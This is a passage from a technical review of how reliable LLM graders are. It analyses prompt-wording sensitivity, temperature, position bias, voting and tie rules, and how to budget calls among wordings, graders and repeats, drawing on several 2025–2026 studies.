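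Under the model, the small losses that Bellibatlu and colleagues found for noisy graders can also be read another way. By their measure, the loss between the two wordings in the table would be 0.06 at temperature 1 and 1 at temperature 0. The small loss is accurate for verdicts at temperature 1, where wording has little influence on the average, but it becomes misleading if the developer later lowers the temperature. Nearly all of the graders in the study ran at temperature 0, so the reported losses may overstate how much wording matters for the same graders at higher temperatures.

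### When to repeat and when to reword

The measurements for Qwen show how much the choice between repeats and new wordings depends on temperature. Suppose a developer shows every wording in both orders, which removes the order effect and the interaction from the average. With 2R calls per wording, the earlier formula for averaging over K wordings then puts the expected squared distance from the grader's own average at

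> wording effect / K + call noise / (2KR)

| Calls per pair of answers | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, both orders, once each (2 calls) | 0.188 | 0.057 |
| One wording, both orders, eight times each (16 calls) | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Eight wordings, both orders, once each (16 calls) | 0.024 | 0.007 |

At temperature 1, averaging eight repeats of the same prompt achieves most of the reduction in squared distance from the grader's own average at that temperature that averaging eight wordings does. At temperature 0, eight repeats barely reduce that distance, while eight wordings reduce it to about an eighth. For a developer who can make only two calls, temperature 0 still gives the more stable result. These figures don't measure distance from the correct verdict. In Feng and colleagues' votes, the effect of lower temperature on accuracy depended on how they treated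 ties.

Repeating the same call can become useful again when the grader reasons before its verdict, because its written reasoning varies and it may reach different conclusions on different attempts. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma 4 reason first for up to 1,024 tokens, at temperature 1, its call noise rose from 0.013 to 0.093 on 32 pairs of answers. In a second test on 80 pairs, it rose from 0.023 to 0.077. The wording effect seemed to fall from 0.013 to 0.002 in the first test, but that drop was not statistically clear. Some models also don't let the developer set the temperature. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the setting and ran at its default.

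Developers can run the comparison on their own grader with four calls per item, sending each of two wordings twice and keeping the answers in the same order. If verdicts agree clearly less often between wordings than between repeats of the same wording, paraphrases are the better use of calls. If the two rates are about equal, repeating one prompt will do nearly as well. With a small sample, developers can detect only a large difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 130 to 250 items per task, and 36 of their 87 usable combinations of grader and task still had too little data to reliably detect a loss of the size they observed.

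## Combining verdicts from five paraphrased prompts

Combining verdicts from several wordings averages out error only if all the wordings describe the same grading task. Researchers disagree about how much of a prompt one can rewrite without changing the task.

### Rewording a question and changing it

One criterion in the bread example was that the answer gives the right cause. A developer can reword the instruction around this criterion, for example by writing "assess" instead of "score", or reword the criterion itself as "the cause stated in the answer is correct". Either change is a paraphrase as long as every answer deserves the same verdict before and after. "The answer gives the right cause and no wrong ones" is not a paraphrase, because an answer that credits both yeast and warm flour could pass the old criterion but would fail the new one.

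Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, deliberately changed the grading standard in this way. Their graders chose between two responses under three criteria. The standard criterion asks only for the better or correct response. The strict one adds that a response with "any material factual or instruction-following error should lose". The evidence-first one tells the grader to check factual support and compliance with the instructions before choosing.

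The strict criterion can reverse a correct verdict. For example, a detailed, helpful response with one wrong date may deserve to beat a thin but error-free one under the standard criterion, but it has to lose under the strict one. The evidence-first criterion mainly changes the procedure, though it also draws attention to two particular qualities. If a verdict changes under these conditions, Ba and colleagues take that as a sign that a person should review it. That is sensible, but a developer shouldn't average the three verdicts.

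Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) define a paraphrase much more narrowly in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They accept typos, extra line breaks and synonyms as variations of one prompt. They treat a prompt with rewritten sentences or a reordered rubric as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test, because such changes can alter a model's output substantially. By contrast, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* that if people agree that two prompts set the same task, a reliable grader should return the same verdicts, however much the sentences differ.

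A large change in output can't settle this dispute, since an unstable grader would also produce one when the two prompts mean the same thing. The number of changed words is a poor guide too, because even a complete rewrite can preserve the grading standard. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini replace five verbs or adjectives in each prompt. Most of the swaps they print are harmless, such as "assess" for "evaluate", but one changes the standard by replacing "consistent" with "coherent". SummEval scores the two separately, because a summary can be well organised and still contradict its source. A better test is whether any text would deserve different verdicts under the two prompts.

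Even the small edits had measurable effects. Choi and colleagues estimated the underlying quality of each text from its scores under all versions of the prompt, then measured how much quality varied among texts with the same score. They called a grader consistent if this spread differed by no more than about 10% between versions. On SummEval, only 11 of 28 combinations of grader and criterion met that limit. The measure can miss a wording that makes the grader harsher on every text by the same amount. Some of the measured differences may also be call noise, because the researchers compared the original prompt with three altered versions but not with a repeat of itself.

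Neither study isolates the effect of rewording the criterion text, so a developer who plans to reword only the criteria can't infer the size of the effect from the results below. Choi and colleagues used synonyms that can fall anywhere in the prompt, and Subasic and colleagues usually rewrote the instructions, the criterion and the descriptions of the score levels together. Subasic and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Deng and others that tried synonyms in rubric scoring.

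### Checking that five prompts mean the same

Subasic and colleagues tested five graders: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The texts came from 12 datasets of conversations, answers to factual questions, and summaries. For each judging task, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of an existing prompt. The 33 pairings of dataset and task, five graders and five wordings made 825 conditions. The researchers set the temperature close to zero, so most of the variation should come from the wording.

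Reviewers checked the paraphrases by reading them, and three language models rated the similarity of each pair of prompts at 79% to 84% on average. A model that turns text into vectors put the average similarity at 0.93 out of 1, although the prompts shared only about 38% of their vocabulary. Three people also rated whether each pair of prompts required the same task, and gave an average of 76 out of 100. These raters largely agreed with one another, but their average score suggests that they saw some differences in meaning.

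Some of the paraphrases change the grading criteria as well as the wording. The original MT-Bench prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One paraphrase lists accuracy, completeness and whether the answer fully addresses the question, and another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A dull but accurate answer could fairly score higher under the first paraphrase than under the original. For three of the four SummEval criteria, one version of the prompt also includes a reference summary that the others omit, so the grader has different evidence as well as different instructions.

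The five prompts for judging factual correctness state the same rules in different words, so they test paraphrasing better than the MT-Bench prompts, which differ much more in meaning. All five require the answer to include everything in the correct answer, including numbers and dates, and not to contradict itself. They also allow extra information and treat a stated possibility as a definite answer.

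### Agreement across the five wordings

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as the kappa for essay scores (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance) but can compare more than two sets of verdicts. The table shows the average kappa over the five graders, along with the lowest and highest values.

| What the grader judged | Verdict | Average kappa | Range over graders |
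|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply interesting? | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Is the reply of good quality? | yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |
| Is the reply specific? | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Is the reply understandable? | yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Factual correctness | 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Support in the evidence | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| Overall quality (MT-Bench prompt) | 1 to 10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
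| Same content as a reference reply | 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |

The overall average kappa across the paraphrased prompts is 0.40, compared with 0.89 when the researchers sent identical prompts five times, on 100 samples per grader. The mismatched MT-Bench prompts explain little of the difference, since the average without them is still only 0.41. For most graders, agreement on factual correctness was also far below the level for identical prompts, even though the paraphrased correctness prompts contain the same rules. However, GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.85 on correctness and Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.90 on support in the evidence, so rewording barely reduced their agreement on these tasks.

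Subasic and colleagues also report lower average agreement of 0.24 overall, 0.21 for yes/no verdicts and 0.28 for the rest. They don't fully explain how these figures relate to the table. The lower figures may include disagreement between graders as well as between wordings. For yes/no tasks, the original prompt's verdict matched the majority of the five wordings on 94.7% of items, which seems unlikely if differences between wordings alone caused the low agreement.

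Part of the answer may lie in kappa itself, which can be low even when verdicts rarely differ. Suppose a grader answers "yes" 95% of the time and two wordings lead to the same verdict on 93% of items. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so

> kappa = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26

This low value correctly shows that the wordings seldom agree on which few replies deserve a "no", but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how many verdicts would change. On the 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales, Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement, which makes the scores look less stable than they are for averaging.

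When the researchers repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Random variation between calls at that temperature therefore produced about as much disagreement as rewording the prompts did at a temperature near zero.

Subasic and colleagues also compared the graders with ten experienced human annotators, who rated 650 items under the same paraphrased instructions. At least three annotators rated each item, and they reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. The researchers cite older studies of annotation guidelines, which found that paraphrasing lowered kappa among people by only about 0.1. People therefore seem to cope better with rewording than these graders do.

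The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers say they normalised the human figures to a range from 0 to 1, but not how. If they rescaled a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, a reported 0.80 would be an ordinary kappa of 0.60. The prompts labelled for the user study also ask only how far a reply conveys the same content as a reference, so the fairest comparison for the human figure may be the graders' 0.39 on that task, not their average over all tasks.

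All five graders are now old. The researchers added GPT-5.1 to show that newer models have the same problem, but they measured how well its scores agreed with GPT-4o's. The two models' scores were close on factual tasks and far apart on summaries. Two graders can disagree even if neither is sensitive to wording, so this comparison doesn't show how paraphrasing a prompt affects GPT-5.1's scores.

### Equally accurate wordings that disagree

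The wording affected individual verdicts much more than overall accuracy. Subasic and colleagues had human ratings for Upheld and LLM-Arena, where graders compared replies with a reference, and for Topical-Chat, a set of conversations. The original prompt ranked third or fourth of the five by correlation with these ratings, but its correlation was at most 0.02 below the best. The best wording on Topical-Chat was not the best on the other two datasets.

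The researchers compared prompts by role description, sentence form, layout, length and choice of verb, and found that none of these was consistently linked to agreement between graders. Stricter output format requirements seemed to help at first, but the effect was no longer statistically clear once the researchers held the other features fixed. Prompts that were closer in meaning, according to the vector model, did not produce more similar verdicts either. A developer therefore has little basis for picking a good wording in advance.

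A smaller test gave a similar result. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Jury-on-Demand, a system that predicts which of ten graders are most likely to agree with people on each text and averages those graders' scores. To test its robustness, they ran the graders again with a slightly different prompt. About 30% of scores changed by one point. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the completeness of summaries, however, its two scores either both matched the human score or both differed from it for 439 of 495 items.

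That 89% somewhat overstates the stability. If the human score is 5 and the grader's score moves from 3 to 4, the item counts as unchanged because neither score matches, even though the second is closer. The second prompt also left out the list of valid scores, so it was not a pure rewording, and the researchers didn't report how many scores would have moved with an exact repeat. The test does show that many scores can move by a point without changing how often a grader agrees with people. The choice of graders was also stable, since on average 3.5 of the 4 graders that the system chose for a text stayed the same.

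Wordings that are about equally accurate but lead to different errors are good candidates for averaging. If one wording is clearly better, the developer should use it alone.

The choice of wording can still decide which model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues had one grader rank four models under each of the five wordings, using 100 items per task. On factual correctness, models changed rank in 43% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On one set of everyday conversations, the ranking never changed. Rankings changed on correctness even though its kappas were higher than those for overall quality, probably because rankings depend on the gaps between the models' scores as well as on the stability of the verdicts. A few changed verdicts can reorder models with nearly equal scores, but not models whose scores are far apart. The researchers did not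 repeat the ranking with an unchanged prompt, so part of the 43% may be call noise.

### Averages, votes and consensus

Subasic and colleagues combined the five verdicts in four ways. Their names for two of the rules reverse the usual meanings of "majority" and "plurality", so plain descriptions are clearer:

- The plain average is the mean of the five scores.
- The most common score is whichever score occurs most often, even if only two wordings produce it.
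- The consensus rule returns a score only if at least three of the five wordings produce it, and otherwise returns nothing.
- The filled consensus rule does the same but uses the plain average when there is no consensus.

For the scores 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the average is 3.8 and the other three rules return 4. For 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, the average is 3.6 and the most common score is still 4, but the consensus rule drops the item and the filled version returns 3.6.

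The table shows the correlation with human ratings.

| Procedure | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Best single wording | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Plain average | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Consensus only | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Filled consensus | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The plain average beat the original prompt on all three datasets, by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. It also beat the best single wording on each dataset, and a developer would need human ratings to identify that wording. The evidence is weaker on LLM-Arena, because the 95% interval for the average (0.47 to 0.57) includes the original prompt's 0.49.

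For scores, the plain average is a better choice than the most common score. Taking the most common score did worse than the original prompt on two of the three datasets, despite using five times as many calls. Like a majority vote on yes/no verdicts, this rule ignores how close the split was, and on a longer scale two matching low scores can override three differing high ones.

The consensus rule has the highest correlations, and Subasic and colleagues recommend it. But it leaves out items on which the wordings disagree, and these are probably harder to judge. Across all the tasks with more than two possible verdicts, only 58.7% of items reached a consensus. A single wording might also correlate better with human judgments on the easier items that remain, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

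The filled consensus rule covers every item, so it can be compared more fairly with the plain average. It did worse than the average on Topical-Chat and LLM-Arena. It kept an advantage on Upheld, 0.61 against 0.54, but the paper gives the same interval for both rules, 0.48 to 0.62, which may be a copying error. These results are not good evidence that consensus improves on averaging when the developer needs a score for every item. Dropping disputed items is still reasonable if a person will judge them instead.

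A short calculation also suggests that selection explains the high consensus figures. Suppose every wording has the same correlation r with human ratings, any two wordings have the same correlation ρ with each other, and their scores are equally spread out. Then

> correlation of the average of K wordings = r / √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

The original prompt gives r, and the result for five wordings then determines ρ, which is about 0.51 for Upheld, 0.66 for Topical-Chat and 0.78 for LLM-Arena. With these values, the formula predicts the result for any other number of wordings.

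| Dataset | One wording | Three (predicted) | Five | Unlimited (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The consensus figures of 0.63 on Upheld and 0.62 on Topical-Chat are higher than averaging should achieve even with unlimited wordings. This would be expected if the consensus rule picks out easier items, but the estimates are too imprecise to prove anything. The table also shows that three wordings should give about three quarters of the gain from five, as three orders did for score levels.

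The experiment can't show how much of the gain requires different wordings. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare five wordings with five calls to a single prompt, and that repeated judging may explain part of the improvement. Near zero temperature, repeats would probably add little. At a temperature of 0.7, repeats disagree about as much as the five wordings did, and averaging them might improve the correlation too. Xu and colleagues ran the equal-budget test for the order of score levels, but their result doesn't necessarily apply to wordings.

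Subasic and colleagues also report that combining wordings gave more reliable results than combining different graders. They caution that their rules treat the five verdicts as independent, which may not be true when all five come from the same model and can share its errors.

### Predicting when one verdict is enough

Five calls per item are expensive, so Subasic and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the item and the prompt, whether the first verdict will match the consensus of all five wordings. The classifier is DeBERTa, a small language model that costs far less to run than a grader. If it predicts a match, the developer keeps the first verdict. Otherwise, the developer also runs the grader with the other four wordings.

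On tasks with more than two possible verdicts, the original prompt's verdict matched the consensus on 44% of items and contradicted it on 14.7%. The other 41.3% had no consensus. When a consensus existed, the original prompt's verdict therefore matched it about three quarters of the time. Subasic and colleagues conclude that more than half of single verdicts disagree with the consensus, but this counts items with no consensus as disagreements.

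The researchers put the cost of their method at 1.99 calls per item, a saving of about 60% compared with five. They first calculate the average cost without the classifier if the developer stops as soon as three verdicts agree. On 37.7% of items this happens after three calls, and the rest count as five, which makes 4.25 calls on average. The classifier correctly passes 69.4% of the items on which one verdict is enough (its true-negative rate). The published sum is

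> 0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.25 ≈ 1.99

The 69.4% is the share of stable items, those on which the first verdict matches a consensus, that stop after one call, but this sum treats it as the share of all items. The classifier correctly sends 85.1% of the other items on for more calls. When 44% of items are stable, the outcome is as follows.

| First verdict | Share of all items | Stop after one call | Go on to other wordings |
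|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a consensus | 44% | 30.5% | 13.5% |
| Contradicts it, or there is none | 56% | 8.4% | 47.6% |
| Total | 100% | 38.9% | 61.1% |

The expected number of calls is then

> 0.389 × 1 + 0.611 × 4.25 ≈ 2.98

This saves about 40% compared with always making five calls, and about 30% compared with stopping when three verdicts agree. The published figure would be right only if every item were stable, in which case one call per item would be enough.

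The corrected sum assumes that the classifier's error rates, which the researchers measured on all their data, also hold for tasks with more than two verdicts. It also assumes that items sent on need the average 4.25 calls, which is probably too low. If the developer always asks the original prompt first, an item on which the first three verdicts agree is stable by definition. The unstable items, which make up most of those sent on, therefore need all five calls. This raises the expected number of calls per item to about 3.2 and lowers the saving over five calls to 36%.

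The paper doesn't make it clear which error rate belongs to which kind of item. The main text labels items that need more calls as 1, but an appendix uses 1 for items whose verdict matches the consensus. If the reported rates follow the appendix, the same simple calculation gives about 2.5 calls and a saving of 50%. Neither reading gives 1.99 calls.

The classifier also stops some items after one call when it shouldn't. By the main text's definition, these are items where the first verdict contradicts the consensus or no consensus exists. They make up 8.4% of all items and more than a fifth of those that stop early, so the developer can't treat an early stop as proof that the wordings would agree.

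For yes/no tasks, the original verdict matched the majority on 94.7% of items, so a developer who only wants to reproduce that majority usually needs just one call. The remaining 5.3% may matter if "no" verdicts are rare and are the cases of interest.

For scores, always averaging three wordings is simpler. It takes three calls, about as many as the classifier would need by the corrected sum, and requires no training data. By the formula above, it should reach correlations of 0.51 to 0.53 on the three datasets with human ratings. The classifier has no comparable figure because Subasic and colleagues measured how well it reproduced the verdicts of all five wordings, not how well it agreed with people.

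## Combining wordings and orders in a four-call vote

A developer who wants to vary both the prompt's wording and the order of the two answers must choose which combinations to run and how to count the verdicts. Feng and colleagues, whose *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* separated the wording effect from call noise, tested both choices with four-call votes.

### Two wordings in both orders, or four wordings split between them

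In a paired design, the developer draws two wordings at random and uses each in both orders. In a spread design, the developer draws four wordings and uses two in one order and the other two in the reverse order. Either way, each answer comes first in two of the four calls, so the average position bias cancels. The designs differ in how much they reduce the wording effect W and the interaction I, which is the part of the position bias that varies with the wording.

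Feng and colleagues measure the error of a vote by comparing the share of votes for each possible verdict with the grader's own average share, then adding up the squared differences. If C is the call noise and the pool of wordings is large, the expected squared error is

> paired design: C/4 + W/2
>
> spread design: C/4 + W/4 + I/4

The paired design averages over only two wordings, which halves the wording effect, but the interaction cancels because each wording appears in both orders. The spread design cuts the wording effect to a quarter. It also leaves a quarter of the interaction, because each wording appears in only one order. The spread design therefore has the lower error exactly when W is larger than I. For a pool of K equally used wordings, its advantage is

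> K/(4(K − 1)) × (W − I)

The factor is 0.3 for six wordings and approaches 0.25 as the pool grows.

The temperature test described earlier, with 48 wordings and 40 pairs of answers, gave values of W, I and C for Qwen3.6-27B. Putting them into the exact formulas gives the expected squared error for four ways of using four calls.

| Four calls per pair of answers | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
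| One wording, one order, four times | 0.165 | 0.285 |
| One wording, both orders, twice each | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| Two wordings, both orders (paired) | 0.094 | 0.028 |
| Four wordings, two in each order (spread) | 0.094 | 0.027 |

At temperature 0, repeating one prompt four times produces about ten times the error of either balanced design. In votes that Feng and colleagues collected separately, the paired design had errors of 0.096 and 0.029, close to the predictions.

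The paired and spread designs barely differ because W and I are nearly equal, which happens when a wording's effect in one order is nearly uncorrelated with its effect in the other. Across 22 test configurations, the median correlation between the two effects was 0.04, and the designs' estimated errors differed by at most 0.0026. In ten further settings, Feng and colleagues compared choosing a design from a small development sample with always using the same design. Accuracy differed by at most 1.77 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically clear. A developer can therefore choose by convenience. The paired design is easier to inspect because it shows, for each wording, whether the verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

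### How a steadier grader can decide less well

A vote that stays closer to the grader's own average may still pick the right answer less often. Under Feng and colleagues' strict rule, an answer wins only if it gets more votes than each of the three other outcomes (the other answer, "tie" and unusable output). Otherwise there is no decision.

A grader without a "tie" option might pick the correct answer 60% of the time under every wording, averaged over the two orders. Its chance of being right is then 0.6 + δ in one order and 0.6 − δ in the other, where δ measures how much it depends on position. Feng and colleagues compare δ = 0 with δ = 0.4.

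| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right verdict in each order | 60%, 60% | 100%, 20% |
| Squared error around the grader's average | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Vote is right | 47.5% | 36% |
| Vote is split 2:2 | 34.6% | 64% |
| Vote is wrong | 17.9% | 0% |
| Vote is right if a coin settles 2:2 splits | 64.8% | 68% |

With δ = 0.4, both calls in the favourable order pick the correct answer. In the other order, both calls pick the wrong answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which produces a 2:2 split. Otherwise the correct answer gets at least three votes. Because two of the four votes never vary, the vote shares fluctuate less and the squared error falls by two thirds. But the chance of a right decision also drops, from 47.5% to 36%.

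Feng and colleagues prove that stronger position dependence has these effects whenever the grader picks the correct answer between one half and two thirds of the time on average. The errors also disappear in the example, so whether this grader has become worse depends on how ties are settled. If a coin flip settles them, the grader is right slightly more often than before.

A single call in a random order is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time for either value of δ. The strict vote uses four times as many calls and makes fewer right decisions, but it also makes far fewer wrong ones.

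### Ties from position bias in real votes

Qwen behaved much like the grader in the example. Feng and colleagues collected eight paired votes for each of the 40 pairs of answers at each temperature. When the temperature dropped from 1 to 0, Qwen's order effect grew and its 2:2 splits rose from 19.1% to 38.8% of votes.

Whether Qwen also became more accurate depends on the counting rule. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points under the strict rule but rose by 8.0 points when a coin flip settled the 2:2 splits. A coin flip settles half of the splits correctly on average, so switching to it from the strict rule raises the estimated effect of temperature by half the rise in splits, or 9.84 points. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points under a rule that ignores "tie" and unusable votes and then takes the majority.

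With only 40 pairs, none of these accuracy changes was statistically clear, but the 9.84-point shift was clearly above zero (95% interval 1.7 to 18.0). The shift was smaller in three later collections (8.4, 3.9 and 4.4 points) but still clearly above zero in each. Gemma 4 31B had far fewer splits (6.9% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0), and its accuracy changed by less than half a point under either rule.

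Feng and colleagues also examined the 929 splits that Qwen produced at temperature 0 across all the collections. In 905 of them, all four calls picked whichever answer came first, and only one split arose because the two wordings favoured different answers. A split is therefore poor evidence that the answers are equally good. Zarei and colleagues count pairs that a grader calls equal in both orders separately from pairs on which its choice reverses when the order is swapped. A developer who uses a four-call vote can do the same by saving the four verdicts along with the result.

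The ties are still somewhat informative, because position mainly decides close cases. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the rate of splits by 37 points on pairs where Qwen's verdicts had only weakly favoured either answer, but by less than one point where they had clearly favoured the correct answer.

An experiment on 120 other pairs supports the link with position. Feng and colleagues falsely told Qwen that the second answer was usually better. Splits in which every call picked the first answer fell from 11.0% to 4.2% of votes, and splits in which every call picked the second rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. The total number of splits did not clearly change. A hint favouring the first answer had no statistically clear effect on Gemma's ties.

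Changing the prompt can have the same side effect as lowering the temperature. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen prompts with three worked examples instead of plain paraphrases, its wording effect fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001. A developer who measured only sensitivity to wording would have missed that the order effect rose from 0.098 to 0.167 and 2:2 splits rose from 27.9% to 36.9%. Strict accuracy dropped by 6.4 points, of which 4.5 came from the extra splits.

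### When a tie is better than a guess

Treating a tie as a failure is only one way to score a vote. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and no decision cost c, somewhere between 0 and 1. The average loss is then

> share of wrong decisions + c × share without a decision

A coin flip between two answers is wrong half of the time, so its average penalty is 0.5 if a wrong verdict counts as 1. Leaving the tie is better when its own penalty, c, is below 0.5. For example, c is 0.1 if having a person settle the pair is a tenth as bad as a wrong verdict. A benchmark that counts undecided pairs as failures sets c to 1, which favours guessing. If a tie earns half a point, guessing and leaving the tie score the same on average.

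A guess that is more accurate than a coin flip lowers the threshold. If the guess is right two thirds of the time, roughly as Llama-3.1-8B's averaged probabilities were on RewardBench, its expected loss is one third, so leaving the tie is better only if c is below one third.

The same calculation can compare two graders. In the example above, the strict vote has a loss of 0.179 + 0.346c without position dependence and 0.64c with strong position bias, so the biased grader has the lower loss when c is below 0.61. For Qwen's real votes, temperature 0 reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 points and increased undecided ones by 14.7 points, so it has the lower loss when c is below about 0.87. That estimate is uncertain, and its advantage is statistically secure only for c below 0.165.

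### One call or a vote on 120 new pairs

Feng and colleagues next tested whether measurements on the 40 original pairs could predict when voting would help on new ones. They considered eight settings, which combined two models (Qwen and Gemma 4), two temperatures (1 and 0) and two rules (strict and coin). For each setting, they used the original pairs and their correct labels to forecast the accuracy of a single call and of a paired vote. They fixed their choice for each setting before collecting any verdicts on 120 new pairs from LLMBar, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

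The table shows how the vote differed from a single call on the new pairs, in percentage points. The accuracy columns follow from the changes in wrong and undecided cases.

| Grader and temperature | Strict rule: wrong | Strict rule: undecided | Strict rule: accuracy | Coin rule: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1 | −12.8 | +16.2 | −3.4 | +5.4 |
| Qwen, 0 | −15.3 | +26.8 | −11.5 | +1.7 |
| Gemma, 1 | −5.0 | +10.4 | −5.4 | −0.5 |
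| Gemma, 0 | −5.2 | +10.7 | −5.5 | −0.6 |

Voting was more accurate in only two of the eight settings, both with Qwen and the coin rule. The option chosen by forecast was the more accurate one in all eight. In the five settings where an earlier test had found a clear difference, the chosen option beat the other option by 5.89 points on average (95% interval 4.48 to 7.30).

The opposite choice is a weak baseline, since no developer would deliberately pick the option with the worse forecast. The gains over a fixed policy were smaller. Across all eight settings, the chosen options were right 79.5% of the time on average, compared with 78.7% for always making one call and 76.2% for always voting. They averaged 1.75 calls per decision, compared with four for always voting. Most of the benefit came from avoiding votes that would have lowered accuracy.

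Accuracy counts an undecided pair as a full error, which penalizes the strict vote heavily. If an undecided pair instead counts as a fraction c of a wrong verdict, the strict vote has a lower loss than a single call when c is below about 0.79 for Qwen at temperature 1, 0.57 for Qwen at temperature 0 and 0.48 for Gemma. For Gemma at temperature 1 with c = 0.1, the vote reduces the loss by 5.0 − 0.1 × 10.4, or about 4.0 points, so it is worthwhile only if its three extra calls each cost less than about 1.3% as much as a wrong verdict.

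A subset of the measurements was enough for the forecasts. With eight calls per pair on the original 40 pairs (two wordings, both orders, two repeats), the resulting choices were on average only 0.16 points less accurate on the new pairs than the best choices. But the calls have to cover both orders. Forecasts based on a single order, which assumed no position bias, missed the rate of 2:2 splits by about 10 points on average, however many calls they used. For Qwen, they also wrongly predicted that a lower temperature would reduce the splits.

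Simple thresholds, such as voting whenever two wordings disagree often enough, did not carry over between the two graders or between the two tie rules, so a developer needs some labelled pairs for each new grader. Both graders gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so the figures may not apply to graders that reason at length.

### What TrustJudge and PGED leave behind

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up each outcome's probabilities across the two orders, including those for a tie, and takes the outcome with the largest sum. This is much the same as averaging the probabilities, as described earlier.

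They compared this with the usual tie rule and looked for contradictions within sets of answers. They counted both circular preferences and cases where a grader rated A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. With Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, the share of sets with a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Since most contradictions involved ties, part of the improvement probably comes from declaring fewer ties. Their accuracy measure also counts every tie as wrong when one answer is better, so it favours a method that breaks ties, much as a value of 1 for c would.

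*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) describes PGED, a method for combining several graders. For each grader, PGED draws an arrow between each pair of answers to show which one the grader prefers. It then merges the arrows from all the graders and removes some until no circular preferences remain. With only two answers, this amounts to keeping the direction with more votes.

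Feng and colleagues applied both methods to 120 pairs of answers, using 12 prompt wordings and a temperature of 1. For each verdict, their version of TrustJudge called one grader four times, and their version of PGED called two graders four times each. The last column shows how often two wordings led to different verdicts.

| Method | Calls | Accuracy | Disagreement between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
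| Single call, Qwen | 1 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Single call, Gemma 4 | 1 | 78.8% | 6.7% |
| TrustJudge, Qwen | 4 | 82.6% | 2.6% |
| TrustJudge, Gemma 4 | 4 | 82.3% | 4.3% |
| PGED, both graders | 8 | 83.5% (86.3% with a coin for ties) | 11.0% |

Qwen gained 15 points from TrustJudge, while Gemma gained only 3.5. Both methods removed all order conflicts, because each verdict combines the two orders. PGED's accuracy again depended on the tie rule, since 5.4% of its votes were evenly split.

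Feng and colleagues looked for the source of the remaining disagreement by forming two TrustJudge or PGED verdicts for the same pair and wording, each from its own calls. Any difference between these two verdicts must be call noise, and the rest of the disagreement between wordings is a lasting effect of the wording.

| Method | Calls per verdict | Disagreement between wordings | Lasting wording effect | After doubling the calls |
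|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustJudge, Qwen | 2 | 2.65% | 2.37 points | 2.59% |
| TrustJudge, Gemma 4 | 2 | 4.32% | 4.18 points | 4.32% |
| PGED, both graders | 4 | 18.3% | 1.1 points | 11.0% |

Doubling the calls helped PGED a lot, because 17.2 of its 18.3 points were call noise. It barely helped TrustJudge, which reads the probabilities directly. These graders nearly always gave their verdict as the first token, so TrustJudge had little randomness left to average out. To reduce its remaining sensitivity, a developer has to use further calls for new wordings instead of repeats. With PGED, repeating the same prompts would still remove most of the disagreement.

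## Dividing a fixed number of calls among wordings, graders and repeats

A developer with extra calls can try new wordings on the same grader, repeat a prompt, or use a different grader. A different grader can correct errors that the first one makes under every wording, but it may also be less accurate. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, helps developers compare these options. The developer first runs a pilot in which several graders score the same responses under several wordings, with repeats. The pilot shows how much graders, wordings and repeats each add to the variance of the scores, and the developer can then use a formula to predict the reliability of designs with different numbers of each.

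### Predicting the reliability of untried designs

Reliability in this theory is a share between 0 and 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* defines it as the part of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, as opposed to the luck of which questions or graders the evaluator drew. For an average over K wordings, M graders and R repeats of each combination, Kishore gives

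> relative error = response-by-wording variance / K + response-by-grader variance / M + three-way variance / (K × M) + call noise / (K × M × R)
>
> reliability = response variance / (response variance + relative error)

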